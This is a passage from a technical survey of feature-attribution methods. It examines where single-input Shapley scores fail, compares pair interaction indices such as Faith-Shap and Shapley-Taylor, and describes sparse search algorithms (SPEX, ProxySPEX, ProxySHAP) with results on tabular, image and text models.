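The *deletion error* for a set S is the absolute difference between the drop in the output when S is removed and the sum of the scores in S. The *insertion error* instead compares that sum with the rise in the output when S is added to a fully masked input. For 3 × AND, the Shapley scores of 1 have a deletion error of 2 for each single input and 1 for each pair, for a total of 9. Scores of 1.5 reduce the total to 6, and no scores give a lower total.

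Finding the lowest total error a single-input attribution can have over all 2^d subsets of d inputs is a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Every such problem has a dual, whose feasible solutions give lower bounds for the original. You et al. use the dual to prove lower bounds on the deletion error for a product of d inputs and on the insertion error for a sum of two overlapping products.

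The proofs don't establish how fast the bounds grow with d. You et al. solved the programmes numerically for 2 to 20 inputs and fitted exponential curves that grow roughly as e^(0.665d) for deletion and e^(0.198d) for insertion. They conjecture that the growth remains exponential beyond that range.

For deletion, the growth can be worked out by hand. All inputs of a product play the same role, so at least one best set of scores gives every input the same value. When the number of inputs d is even, 2/d is one such value, and the total error is C(d,d/2) − 1. For 20 inputs this is 184,755, very close to the fitted curve. The error grows exponentially, at a rate that approaches doubling with each added input.

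But the number of sets also doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 sets, so the average deletion error is only 0.18 for an output that ranges from 0 to 1, and this average falls as d increases. That the total error grows exponentially therefore does not mean that per-input scores become exponentially worse at predicting the effect of a typical removal.

The average insertion error over all maskings can be low even when an explanation predicts the wrong output for the complete input, which is the one people want explained. With 18 inputs, setting every score to zero gives a total error of only 128 over 262,144 sets, an average below 0.0005, because the two products are zero for almost every set. But this explanation predicts 0 for the complete input, where the true output is 2.

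The errors come from multiplying the inputs, so independent inputs would have the same errors. You et al. attribute the difficulty to correlated features, but their theorems don't involve a data distribution.

### Scores for groups

Assigning scores to groups of inputs removes the insertion and deletion errors. For a product of d inputs, one group containing all of them gets a score of 1. This score counts towards an insertion only when the whole group is inserted, and towards a deletion as soon as any member is removed, which matches the product exactly. You et al. prove that any polynomial whose terms involve m different sets of inputs needs at most m groups for zero insertion and deletion error.

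With a baseline of zero, these group scores are the Harsanyi dividends, and zero insertion error is equivalent to the formula that v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of S. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a short explanation, since an OR still needs one group for every non-empty subset of its inputs.

The Sum-of-Parts model adds an attention module to an existing network to learn useful groups of inputs. For each example, the module selects up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the image patches or words. The original network, with its weights frozen, makes a prediction from each group alone. Another module assigns a weight to each group, and the final prediction is the weighted sum of the group predictions.

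On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with marked objects, Sum-of-Parts classified 73.3% of images correctly, compared with 90.3% for the original network. Weiqiu You and colleagues also converted attribution methods into models for comparison by keeping only the 20% of inputs that each method scored highest. The model based on Shapley values came second to Sum-of-Parts, and the one based on LIME reached 67.3%. BagNet, an earlier design that adds up evidence from fixed patches, reached 49.9%. On questions about short texts, Sum-of-Parts and the best converted attribution method were both right 63.4% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the original network.

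These comparisons don't test the theorem, because none of the alternatives adds up separate effects of single inputs. The converted methods use per-input scores to choose one group, then let the network combine all the inputs in it. Still, using five groups instead of two lowered the error on ImageNet-S by 6 percentage points, and using more than five brought little further improvement.

The model's groups also differ from those in the theorem. A full network computes each group's score, which can reflect any interaction within a fifth of the image. The groups and weights depend on the whole input, so removing one patch can change them all. The weighted sum shows exactly how the model combined its group predictions, but not why each group led to its prediction.

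### Relevant inputs with a score of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva criticise Shapley values on logical grounds. They look for *abductive explanations*, which are minimal sets of inputs that, when held at their current values, guarantee the classification whatever values the other inputs take. An input is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a classifier that outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. Fixing x₁ and x₂ guarantees this output, and no other minimal set of inputs does, so x₃ is irrelevant. But if the missing inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the Shapley values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are −1/4, −3/8 and 1/8. x₃ has a nonzero score because the Shapley value includes cases where x₁ is unknown and the classifier might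 output x₃.

An irrelevant input can rank above a relevant one. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva give a function of four inputs for which one example has two abductive explanations, one consisting of inputs 1 and 2 and the other of inputs 2 and 4. The Shapley values of inputs 1 to 4 are −1/8, −1/3, 1/12 and 0, respectively. Input 3 is irrelevant because it appears in neither explanation, yet its score is nonzero, while input 4 is relevant and scores zero. Input 4's value raises the average output when input 1 is known and lowers it by the same amount when input 2 is known, so the effects cancel.

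Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of inputs above two or three. This doesn't show how common they are among trained models, and the proof assumes Boolean functions and uniformly distributed inputs. The definition of relevance is also only one of several reasonable ones. An abductive explanation has to hold for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that never occur in the data, whereas a Shapley value averages over all these combinations.

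I would therefore say this refutes one use of Shapley values, not the values themselves. A score of zero doesn't show that an input is irrelevant to a classification, and a high score doesn't show that the input is needed to guarantee that classification. When a guarantee is needed, it is better to compute one directly. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) does this for neural additive models that include interactions, by finding minimal sets of inputs that provably suffice for the prediction.

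### What a single score is good for

Defenders of attribution can reply that a summary can be useful without reproducing the function it summarises, just as an average income is useful without revealing anyone's salary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as splitting one prediction into contributions from its inputs. It treats explanation as a broader category, and the effect of changing an input in the real world as a causal question that most attribution methods don't answer.

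By this standard, the scores of 1, 1 and 1 are correct for all three functions. The Shapley value is the only rule that divides the whole output among the inputs, gives equal scores to inputs with equal effects, gives nothing to inputs with no effect, and is linear. If three people jointly earn 3 and all of them are needed, it is sensible to split the money equally, but the shares don't predict what the group would earn if one person left.

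Attributions also predict the effects of removing inputs well where interactions are weak. A Shapley value averages the effects of adding an input in different contexts, so if these effects differ by at most δ, the score is within δ of each of them. Enouen and Liu make this link precise by proving a correspondence between SHAP, the standard method for Shapley scores, and functions without interactions. In the protein data of Park and colleagues, single-mutation effects on a suitable scale predicted most of the variance, so one score per mutation would lose little for most purposes.

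The spread of an input's added effects is also easy to report, because estimating Shapley values from random orders already requires computing each effect. For the sum, the added effect is always 1. For the AND and the OR, it is 3 in a third of the orders and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is 1.4. Recording the input's position in each order distinguishes the AND from the OR, because the effect of 3 occurs when the input is added last for the AND and first for the OR.

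Several questions about a single input have exact answers, as long as one uses the right score:

| Question | Score that answers it |
|---|---|
| How much does the output drop if only this input is masked? | Occlusion |
| How much does the input do with everything else masked? | Its dividend of order one |
| What is its average effect when the others come and go at random? | −2 times its Fourier coefficient |
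| What would a very small change in its value do? | Gradient |
| What is its share of the total under Shapley's rules? | Shapley value |

Different single-input attribution methods can all give the same input different scores, and one method's score can't substitute for another's unless interactions are weak. A single-input score also can't show which other inputs an input interacts with, whether its effect requires them, or whether it could replace them.

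Adding up scores also fails to predict the effect of removing several inputs. In the opening example, the Shapley values of any two of the three inputs add up to 2 for all three functions. Removing both inputs lowers the output by 2 for the sum, by 3 for the AND and by 0 for the OR. Even exact occlusion scores fail, since the scores of any two inputs add up to 6 for the AND, twice its entire output.

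## How much pairs and small groups of inputs can explain

Scores for pairs of inputs fix the simplest of these failures. If a network's masked outputs contain only single-input and pairwise effects, n single-input scores and n(n−1)/2 pair scores predict those outputs exactly, even when several inputs are removed together. If larger groups also interact, a method that scores only single inputs and pairs must either drop the larger groups' effects or divide them among those scores. Most methods divide them, but in different proportions.

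### Three averages of a joint effect

The pair scores based on the Shapley value all average the joint effect of two inputs, Δ(i,j,K), over the possible contexts K. They differ in the weight they give to each context size.

The *Shapley interaction index*, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in game theory in 1999, treats the two inputs as one unit. It adds this unit and the other inputs in random order, and measures the pair's joint effect in the context of the inputs added before it. The pair is equally likely to be added at any position, so every context size has the same total weight.

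*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) keeps the two inputs separate. In each random order, the context is the set of inputs that come before both members of the pair. One of the two usually comes early, so small contexts get the most weight, with 2(n−m−1)/(n(n−1)) for contexts of size m. The index credits a single input only with its effect when all other inputs are masked. Deng and colleagues used the same weights in their formula for splitting a network's output by context size, so their formula is the second-order Shapley-Taylor index in another notation.

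Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from the fact that Shapley values solve a least-squares problem. They keep the problem's weights μ(S) but allow a score E(T) for every set of up to k inputs, and minimise

Σ μ(S) (v(S) − Σ E(T))²,

where the outer sum runs over all sets S and the inner sum over the subsets T of S with at most k members. The scores must reproduce the fully masked and the complete output exactly. Tsai and colleagues prove that this is the only index of the least-squares type that keeps the four rules behind the Shapley value. For pairs, the solution is once more an average of joint effects, with a weight proportional to (m+1)(n−m−1), so contexts with about half of the other inputs visible count most.

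### Where a three-way effect goes

Suppose the output is w when three inputs are all present and 0 otherwise. The joint effect of any two of them is w when the third is present and 0 when it is masked. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one input, and the third input precedes it in half of the orders, so each pair gets w/2. Under Shapley-Taylor, the third input has to precede both of the others, which happens in one-third of the orders, so each pair gets w/3.

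The Faith-Shap scores follow from the least-squares problem. By symmetry, every single input has the same score a and every pair the same score b. With three inputs, the six partial maskings have equal weight. The scores predict a when one input is present and 2a + b when two are, and the true output is 0 in both cases, so the error to minimise is

3a² + 3(2a + b)².

Matching the complete output requires 3a + 3b = w, or b = w/3 − a. The error is then 3a² + 3(a + w/3)², which is smallest at a = −w/6. Each pair therefore gets w/2, and each single input gets −w/6, which brings the total back down to w.

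*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) presents Integrated Hessians, which uses derivatives instead of masking inputs. The method computes the Integrated Gradients score of input i, treats that score as a function of the whole input, and applies Integrated Gradients again to find how much input j contributes to it. For the product w·x₁x₂x₃, with every input at 1 and a baseline of 0, each application divides the effect equally among the three inputs. Every ordered pair of different inputs gets w/9, so each unordered pair gets 2w/9, and each input keeps w/9 as its main effect.

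| Method | Each single input | Each pair | Sum of all scores | R squared on the eight maskings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, with Shapley values | w/3 | w/2 | 5w/2 | −6.6 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | w/3 | w | 0.62 |
| Faith-Shap | −w/6 | w/2 | w | 0.81 |
| Integrated Hessians | w/9 | 2w/9 | w | 0.28 |

The scores in the first row were never meant to be added up. A later variant, the n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), keeps the pair scores of w/2 and lowers the single scores so that the total is correct. With three inputs, this gives the same result as Faith-Shap. No model that uses only single-input and pair effects can exceed an R squared of 0.86 here.

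Integrated Hessians does not isolate pairwise effects even when a function contains nothing else. If the function is a product of two inputs and its value is w, the method assigns w/2 to the pair and a main effect of w/4 to each input, although neither input has any effect without the other. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* extends the method by applying Integrated Gradients three times, and recovers two planted three-input interactions from 500 noisy examples of a function with eight inputs. But for a product of three inputs with value w, only 6 of the 27 resulting scores involve all three inputs. Those six add up to 2w/9, while the scores that involve exactly two inputs add up to 2w/3.

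ReLU networks are also difficult for this method because they are piecewise linear. Their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and their interactions come entirely from the boundaries between the linear pieces. Janizek and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation.

### Pairs as shadows of larger groups

Faith-Shap scores of w/2 for each of three pairs and −w/6 for each of three single inputs don't show whether the network computes a three-way effect. A function that outputs 0, 0 and w with one, two and three inputs present has these scores. So does a function that has the same numbers as its dividends and no three-way dividend, which outputs −w/6, w/6 and w. Measuring a pair's joint effect with the third input masked distinguishes the two, because the effect is 0 in the first function and w/2 in the second.

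A pair score of zero is ambiguous too. If two inputs have a pairwise dividend of −w/2 and belong to a triple with a dividend of w, their Faith-Shap score is zero.

Enouen and Liu tabulate how three indices divide the joint effect of a larger group among its pairs. When t inputs have a joint effect of size w, each pair gets w/(t−1) under the Shapley interaction index, 2w/(t(t−1)) under Shapley-Taylor and 6w/(t(t+1)) under Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap therefore spreads a ten-way effect over 45 pairs, each with a score of about 0.05w. A researcher who lists only strong pairs would miss all of them, although their scores add up to 2.45w. The single-input scores add up to −1.45w, which brings the total to w.

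How much single inputs and pairs can explain depends on the function. The best model using only these terms explains 86% of the variance of an AND of three inputs, 67% for four, 48% for five and 5% for ten. But a pairwise model can explain a function well even when its high-order dividends are large, as it did for the ten-input ReLU unit with a threshold of 5.

An example from Tsai and colleagues illustrates the same point and shows how much the indices can disagree. Eleven people work on a task. Each contributes 1, each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation, and nobody can do the task alone. Without the last condition, which changes only 11 of the 2,048 outputs, the function would be exactly pairwise, with single effects of 1 and pair effects of −0.1. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.091 to each pair, close to those effects. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to each person, because one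 person alone achieves nothing, and +0.1 to each pair. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0.

The same pair of workers appears to clash, cooperate or not interact, depending on the index. This function isn't second-order by Tsai and colleagues' own definition, although they describe it that way, because its dividends include −3 for every triple and −11 for the whole group. The pairwise fit is good because those large dividends nearly cancel for every group of two or more.

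Muschalik and colleagues measured how well the scores predict the masked outputs of real models as the maximum group size, or order, increases. Going from single inputs to pairs greatly improved the predictions in most of their applications, but helped less where interactions among large groups dominated. Faith-Shap's predictions improve with every added order because it directly minimises the prediction error. Predictions from Shapley-Taylor and n-Shapley values can get worse because both methods must satisfy other constraints. Faith-Shap is therefore the natural choice for predicting masked outputs, while Shapley-Taylor has the advantage that its scores below the top order are plain dividends.

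### When the scores identify the function

Enouen and Liu prove two theorems about when such scores are adequate. SHAP "succeeds" on every hypothesis about a class of functions if and only if the functions in the class have no interactions. Faith-Shap with groups of up to k inputs succeeds if and only if the functions have no interactions among more than k inputs.

For a given example, each input has a curve showing its Shapley value as that input varies over its whole range while the others stay fixed. The sum of these curves is an additive function. SHAP succeeds here if the curves are enough to identify which function in the class the model computes, and so to answer any yes-or-no question about that function. This is a stricter test than giving correct scores for one prediction. For groups of up to k inputs, surfaces over several inputs replace the curves.

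Shapley curves from a single example can't always distinguish an interaction from an additive model. Suppose two inputs are independent with mean zero, and the example is x₁ = x₂ = 1. For the model x₁x₂, the Shapley value of x₁ is x₁x₂/2, so varying x₁ with x₂ fixed at 1 gives the curve x₁/2. The additive model (x₁ + x₂)/2 gives the same curve, and the curves for x₂ also match. But at x₁ = x₂ = −1, the first model outputs 1 and the second −1. Curves from a second example, such as (1, −1), would distinguish the two models.

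This standard differs from the one in Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which concerned single scores. A whole curve also shows how the score changes as the input changes.

The proof of the "only if" half of the theorem assumes that the class of possible models includes all interaction-free functions, which is reasonable for neural networks. Without a rich enough class, this half can fail. For example, if someone already knows that the model is either x₁x₂ or 2x₁x₂, the Shapley values show which one it is, despite the interaction.

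A more practical difficulty is how to define an interaction. Enouen and Liu use conditional sampling, under which even x₁ + x₂ has an interaction when its inputs are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the Shapley curve of x₁ rises by 1.25 for each unit of x₁, but the model's output rises by only 1. They prove that the functions without interactions in this sense are a proper subset of the additive functions.

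An additive model can match a network perfectly while correlations still distort the Shapley curves. This weakens the test recommended to practitioners, which is to train an additive model on the same data and trust SHAP if the model is as accurate as the network. The test is more informative when the additive model is less accurate. If the network had no interactions under masking, its output would be a sum of functions of single inputs, which a well-trained additive model could match. A gap that remains after good training therefore means that the network combines inputs.

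### Tables

Enouen and Liu applied the test to two tabular datasets. The first records hourly demand for rental bicycles, with 13 inputs such as the hour, the weather and whether it is a working day. A neural network left 6.59% of the variance in demand unexplained, and an additive model with only single-input effects left 17.4%. The paper labels these figures R squared, but lower is better. An additive model with 20 selected groups of up to three inputs left 6.23%, slightly less than the network. Much of the improvement over the single-input model probably comes from one pair, the hour and the working day, because commuters make demand peak at different times on weekdays and weekends.

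The second task is to predict which of seven types of tree covers a plot of land from 11 inputs. The network was right 80.4% of the time, the single-input model 72.4%, and a model with 50 groups of up to five inputs 82.2%. The grouped model's gain of almost ten points over the single-input model must come from real joint effects or from better training of the larger model. Enouen and Liu present the result as a case of redundancy, since altitude and soil type are strongly correlated, but correlation alone can't explain the gap, because a single-input model can represent any additive function however its inputs are related.

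Neither experiment separates pairs from larger groups, but an earlier study does. In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu trained additive models on seven datasets, varying the maximum group size. To choose the groups, they trained an ordinary network and measured how strongly its inputs interact. They considered a larger group only if more than half of its subsets with one member fewer had already passed a threshold. The first five rows below give the mean squared error, where lower is better. The last two give the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where higher is better.

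| Dataset | Examples | Single inputs | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to five | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 17,379 | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| California house prices | 20,640 | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Appliance energy use | 19,735 | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
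| Release year of songs | 515,345 | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
| Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | 32,254 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Higgs boson detection | 11,000,000 | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

On each of the five smaller datasets, either pairs bring most of the available improvement or single inputs are already best. On the song and Higgs datasets, which are by far the largest, the network outperforms even models that use groups of five inputs. Single inputs and pairs may therefore be enough on many tabular datasets partly because a few thousand examples are too few to learn anything more complicated, rather than because the underlying relationships are simple.

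The results in the same study depend heavily on training. Its ordinary network barely outperformed single inputs on the bicycle data, so comparing against that network alone would have suggested that interactions are unimportant there. A different pairs-only model, NODE-GA²M, reached 0.806 on songs and 0.811 on Higgs, both better than the study's own model with groups of five. On these two datasets, part of the apparent need for larger groups came from comparing against weaker pairwise models.

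Newer results on tabular data support the same conclusion. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared several models on six tabular datasets, including the explainable boosting machine, an additive model built from small decision trees. On bicycle rentals, the explainable boosting machine's typical error fell from 99.8 rentals an hour with single inputs to 49.4 with pairs. The best unrestricted model reached 40.6, so pairs closed about 90% of the gap in squared error. On California house prices, the pairwise model matched the best unrestricted one. On the three classification datasets (Titanic passengers, census records and diabetes), pairs improved the ranking score by at most 0.008, because single inputs already did nearly as well as anything else.

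Koike also warns that a pairwise model may still be hard to read, because its heat maps can be irregular and numerous. His own model allows just 15 components, each a smooth hill or valley over two inputs. Its error on the bicycle data was 66.0, much lower than any single-input model's but higher than with unrestricted pairs. So some of the accuracy of pairwise models comes from fine detail that a person would struggle to interpret.

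Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, looked for interactions in TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on artificial tables, and added the most frequent ones to an explainable boosting machine. With four interactions of up to three inputs each, this model had an average rank of 2.26 among six models on small regression datasets, compared with 1.63 for TabPFN and 3.30 for XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method. Ranks don't show how large the differences in error were, and the datasets all had fewer than 2,000 examples and fewer than ten inputs. The selected interactions also gave better predictions than interactions chosen by a standard method limited to pairs, but the improvement could come from a better choice of pairs rather than from the added triples.

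For most small and medium-sized tables, pairs of inputs are enough to predict about as well as a network, and often only a few pairs are needed. For tables with hundreds of thousands of examples, this needs to be checked on each dataset.

### Images

The results for photographs are very different. Enouen and Liu trained networks to recognise 200 species of birds. Their additive models were ResNet-50s modified to add up evidence from separate square blocks of an image, each made of one or more 16 × 16-pixel patches.

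| Model | Correct species (200) | Correct family (37) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over single patches | 33.2% | 53.7% |
| Sum over 2 × 2 blocks | 45.8% | 66.3% |
| Sum over 3 × 3 blocks | 46.8% | 66.8% |
| Full ResNet-50 | 65.0% | 81.8% |

Enouen and Liu conclude that SHAP oversimplifies what the ResNet does. This is very plausible for single patches, since training alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 32 percentage points. The gap was even larger for BagNet, the patch-based design that You and colleagues tested.

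The remaining gap of 18 points for 3 × 3 blocks is harder to interpret. The model can represent interactions among up to nine patches, but only if they all fit into one block. If the images have the usual 224 × 224 pixels, they contain 196 patches and 19,110 pairs of patches, and only about a tenth of those pairs fit into a 3 × 3 block. A bird's species may depend on the colour of its head together with the pattern on its tail, which is a pairwise interaction that none of the additive models can represent. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that the gap could come from long-range or higher-order interactions.

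They also raise a third possibility, poorer training. All the models started mostly from weights learned in an ordinary network, where information passes freely between distant parts of an image. Cutting those connections probably makes the weights less useful, and some 6,000 labelled photographs, about 30 per species, are not many for relearning them.

Two further experiments could separate these explanations. An additive model with a function for every pair of patches, near or far, would show how much of the gap comes from pairs of distant patches. Training the additive models to copy the ResNet's outputs on many unlabelled photographs would remove the shortage of examples. If a sum over all pairs still fell well short after that, high-order interactions would be the likely reason. So far, the bird experiment shows that image networks rely on joint effects of patches, but not that these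 effects involve many patches at once.

### Text

Enouen and Liu ran no experiments on text, and the pair scores for language come mainly from individual examples. Tsai and colleagues computed Faith-Shap scores for a BERT model that classifies film reviews from their first two sentences. In "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their interaction was +0.818. In a negative review, "only" and "good" each had a positive score, but their interaction was −0.375. Janizek and colleagues compared two models on "this movie was not bad". A pre-trained transformer classified it as positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative and had mostly negative interactions, for example between "movie" and "not".

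Pairs capture something here that single words miss, and they help explain why one model is right and the other wrong. Other high scores are less meaningful. "Appalling" and "waste" had an interaction of +0.357 in a review that the model correctly classified as negative. This is most likely an effect of the scale, because the output is a probability and either word alone already brings it close to zero.

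These examples also can't show that the interactions are only pairwise. The score for "Never" and "forgot" includes half of any three-way effect that the two words have with a third, such as "movie". Testing whether pairs suffice for text would require comparing a pairwise explanation with one that allows larger groups, using masked versions of the same sentences that weren't used to fit either explanation. This is difficult because a 300-word review has 44,850 pairs and almost 4.5 million triples.

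## Finding higher-order interactions without testing every combination

The number of possible interactions grows too fast to check them all. A hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs but about 75 million sets of five, and computing the dividends of all sets of up to five inputs would take about 79 million masked outputs. If only a few interactions are strong, a search can use far fewer outputs. Twenty-seven well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one set out of 79 million, so a few thousand answers could in principle identify a hundred strong interactions.

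All the search methods below therefore depend on sparsity. The theorems about sparsity have the gaps described earlier, but measurements keep supporting it. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced the outputs of language models on masked inputs.

### Controlled collisions in SPEX

SPEX, an algorithm by Kang and colleagues, searches for large Fourier coefficients. It first draws eight random groups, each containing about half of the inputs. Flipping a group masks its kept inputs and restores its masked ones. SPEX runs the network once for each of the 256 combinations of flipped groups.

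A Fourier transform of these 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, each the sum of many coefficients. The coefficients of two sets fall into the same sum if, for each of the eight groups, both sets have an even number of members in the group or both have an odd number. When few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient. If 100 large coefficients fall at random into 256 sums, each has a 68% chance of being the only large one in its sum. SPEX uses three independent draws of groups, which raises the chance that a large coefficient is the only one in its sum at least once to 97%.

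A sum with one large coefficient shows roughly how large that coefficient is, but not which set of inputs it belongs to. To find the set, SPEX runs the 256 maskings again with a *shift*, which flips the same extra group of inputs in every masking. The shift reverses a coefficient's sign if an odd number of the inputs in its set are flipped. For the pair "never" and "fails", flipping only "never" reverses the sign, but flipping both words doesn't.

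Flipping one input at a time would identify any set, but would take 100 shifts for 100 inputs. SPEX needs only 40, which it gets from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used in digital communication. The sender of a coded message adds parity checks, and the receiver uses the failed checks to work out which bits arrived wrong. SPEX treats the members of the unknown set as the wrong bits and the sign reversals as the failed checks.

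The smaller coefficients in a sum act as noise and can reverse some of the signs. Kang and colleagues use a code that corrects up to five errors in their experiments. They prove that basic decoding succeeds if the number of inputs in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so decoding is guaranteed to work for a pair with up to three wrong signs, but for a set of five only if every sign is correct. SPEX relaxes this condition somewhat by decoding again with the least certain signs reversed.

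After decoding a set, SPEX estimates its coefficient and subtracts it from every sum that contains it. This can leave only one large coefficient in one of those sums, so SPEX tries to decode the sums again, repeating the process until it finds nothing new. This exchange between sums and coefficients is called message passing. The recovered coefficients define the *surrogate function*, a weighted sum of parity functions that predicts the network's output on any masking. With 100 inputs, SPEX uses three draws of 256 settings each and runs every setting 41 times, once without a shift, for a total of 31,488 masked outputs. With 1,000 inputs, the total is about 43,000.

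### Accuracy on masked text

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, which a small classifier (DistilBERT) rated as positive or negative. They also tested it on two question-answering tasks, HotpotQA and DROP, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the inputs are sentences. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and the inputs are words. The table gives the average R squared on 10,000 random maskings per example. The middle columns show regressions that include every set of inputs up to the stated size, where feasible.

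| Text | Single inputs | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to four | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – | 0.97 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.57 |
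| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | – | – | 0.55 |

In these results for short texts, pairs are nearly enough to explain the sentiment of a short review, but not the answers to questions that draw on several articles. In the shortest HotpotQA examples, triples add 14 points to what pairs explain and sets of four add another 7, which leaves about a sixth of the variance for higher orders. Some of that remainder may be irregular behaviour rather than useful structure, because Kang and colleagues ran the Llama model at reduced numerical precision. For texts of up to 14 units, the number of maskings used for fitting exceeds the number possible, so these gains come close to each order's actual share of the variance. This also means that the perfect score on the shortest reviews doesn't test the search.

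The regressions on all pairs become too slow for longer texts, so Kang and colleagues compare SPEX with single-input methods and report an improvement of up to 20%. For texts of 64 units or more, SPEX's R squared is 4 to 24 percentage points higher than that of the best single-input method.

The number of coefficients SPEX finds falls from 370 in the shortest reviews to 82 in the longest. This probably reflects a limit on what SPEX can detect, since a network seems unlikely to use fewer interactions to read 1,500 words than to read 12. The search always has 256 sums per draw, and in a long text many small coefficients add noise to each sum.

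SHAP's faithfulness scores are below zero in most of the comparisons and fall to −17.3 on the longest reviews, but this measure puts SHAP at a disadvantage. It uses uniformly random maskings, and nearly all of these keep between 450 and 550 words of a 1,000-word text. Shapley values, however, come from a fit that gives most weight to maskings that keep almost none or almost all of the words.

Suppose the output is q², where q is the share of 1,000 words kept. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/1,000, so SHAP predicts q. Near q = 0.5, it predicts about 0.5, but the output is about 0.25. The outputs vary so little across random maskings that this nearly constant error gives an R squared of about −249. Subtracting 0.25 from every prediction raises it above 0.99. A very negative R squared can therefore come from a wrong constant, even when the scores for the words are right.

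In another test, Kang and colleagues stayed closer to the complete text by masking only the few inputs that each method ranked most influential. In long texts, masking the inputs chosen by SPEX changed the output more than masking those chosen by single-input methods. This is better evidence that interactions matter for ordinary predictions.

### Boosted trees as a proxy

Thirty thousand runs are too many for a large model. Butler and colleagues reduce the number by using the hierarchy described earlier, in which removing one input from a strongly interacting set usually leaves a set that also interacts strongly. They found that nearly all strong sets could be built from the empty set by adding one input at a time, with every set along the way also strong. A stricter condition, that every subset must be strong, held less often as they included more coefficients.

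Part of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier basis. An AND of three inputs has only one nonzero dividend, the one for the triple, but the Fourier coefficients of all seven non-empty subsets of its inputs are the same size. The AND therefore passes all three tests perfectly, even though no single input or pair has any effect alone. The hierarchy is useful for a search, but it doesn't show that the network built its larger interactions out of smaller ones.

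ProxySPEX starts by running the network on random maskings and fitting gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. There are hundreds or thousands of these decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A tree grows by splitting the maskings according to whether a particular input is masked, using the input that most reduces the error, and then splitting each branch again in the same way. A tree can therefore split on "fails" and then on "never", which captures how the effect of "fails" depends on "never".

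A tree's Fourier coefficients can be computed with simple arithmetic. If a tree has one split and predicts a when the input is masked and b when it is kept, its constant term is (a+b)/2 and the input's coefficient is (a−b)/2. In a larger tree, the same rule combines the two branches' coefficients at each split. For each set of inputs in the branches, half the sum of the two coefficients becomes the coefficient of that set, and half the difference becomes the coefficient of that set plus the splitting input. Adding the coefficients across all the trees gives the proxy's exact coefficients.

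ProxySPEX then keeps only the largest coefficients and refits them to the network's outputs if this improves predictions in cross-validation. About 200 coefficients predicted the outputs as well as the full proxy did, on both reviews of 256 to 512 words and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words.

ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. It was only about three times faster for the review classifier and five times faster for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, because fitting the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear fit with single inputs across these two tasks and the two question-answering tasks.

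*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trees but replaces the extraction of Fourier coefficients, which can take on the order of 4^d steps for a tree of depth d. Its method, ProxySHAP, computes Shapley interaction scores directly from the leaves, in time proportional to the size of the tree. It can also estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them back. In tests across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, and it could score pairs among more than 1,000 inputs.

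The correction mainly helps with low orders and few inputs, because its variance grows roughly as n^(k−1) for interactions of order k among n inputs. For sets of five among 100 inputs, it would need far more than 100 million masked outputs, which is more than the number of such sets. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. For high orders in long texts, the scores are therefore only as accurate as the trees. In many of the tabular tests, the model being explained was a set of boosted trees, which favours a tree proxy. However, ProxySHAP also did better on language, image and graph networks.

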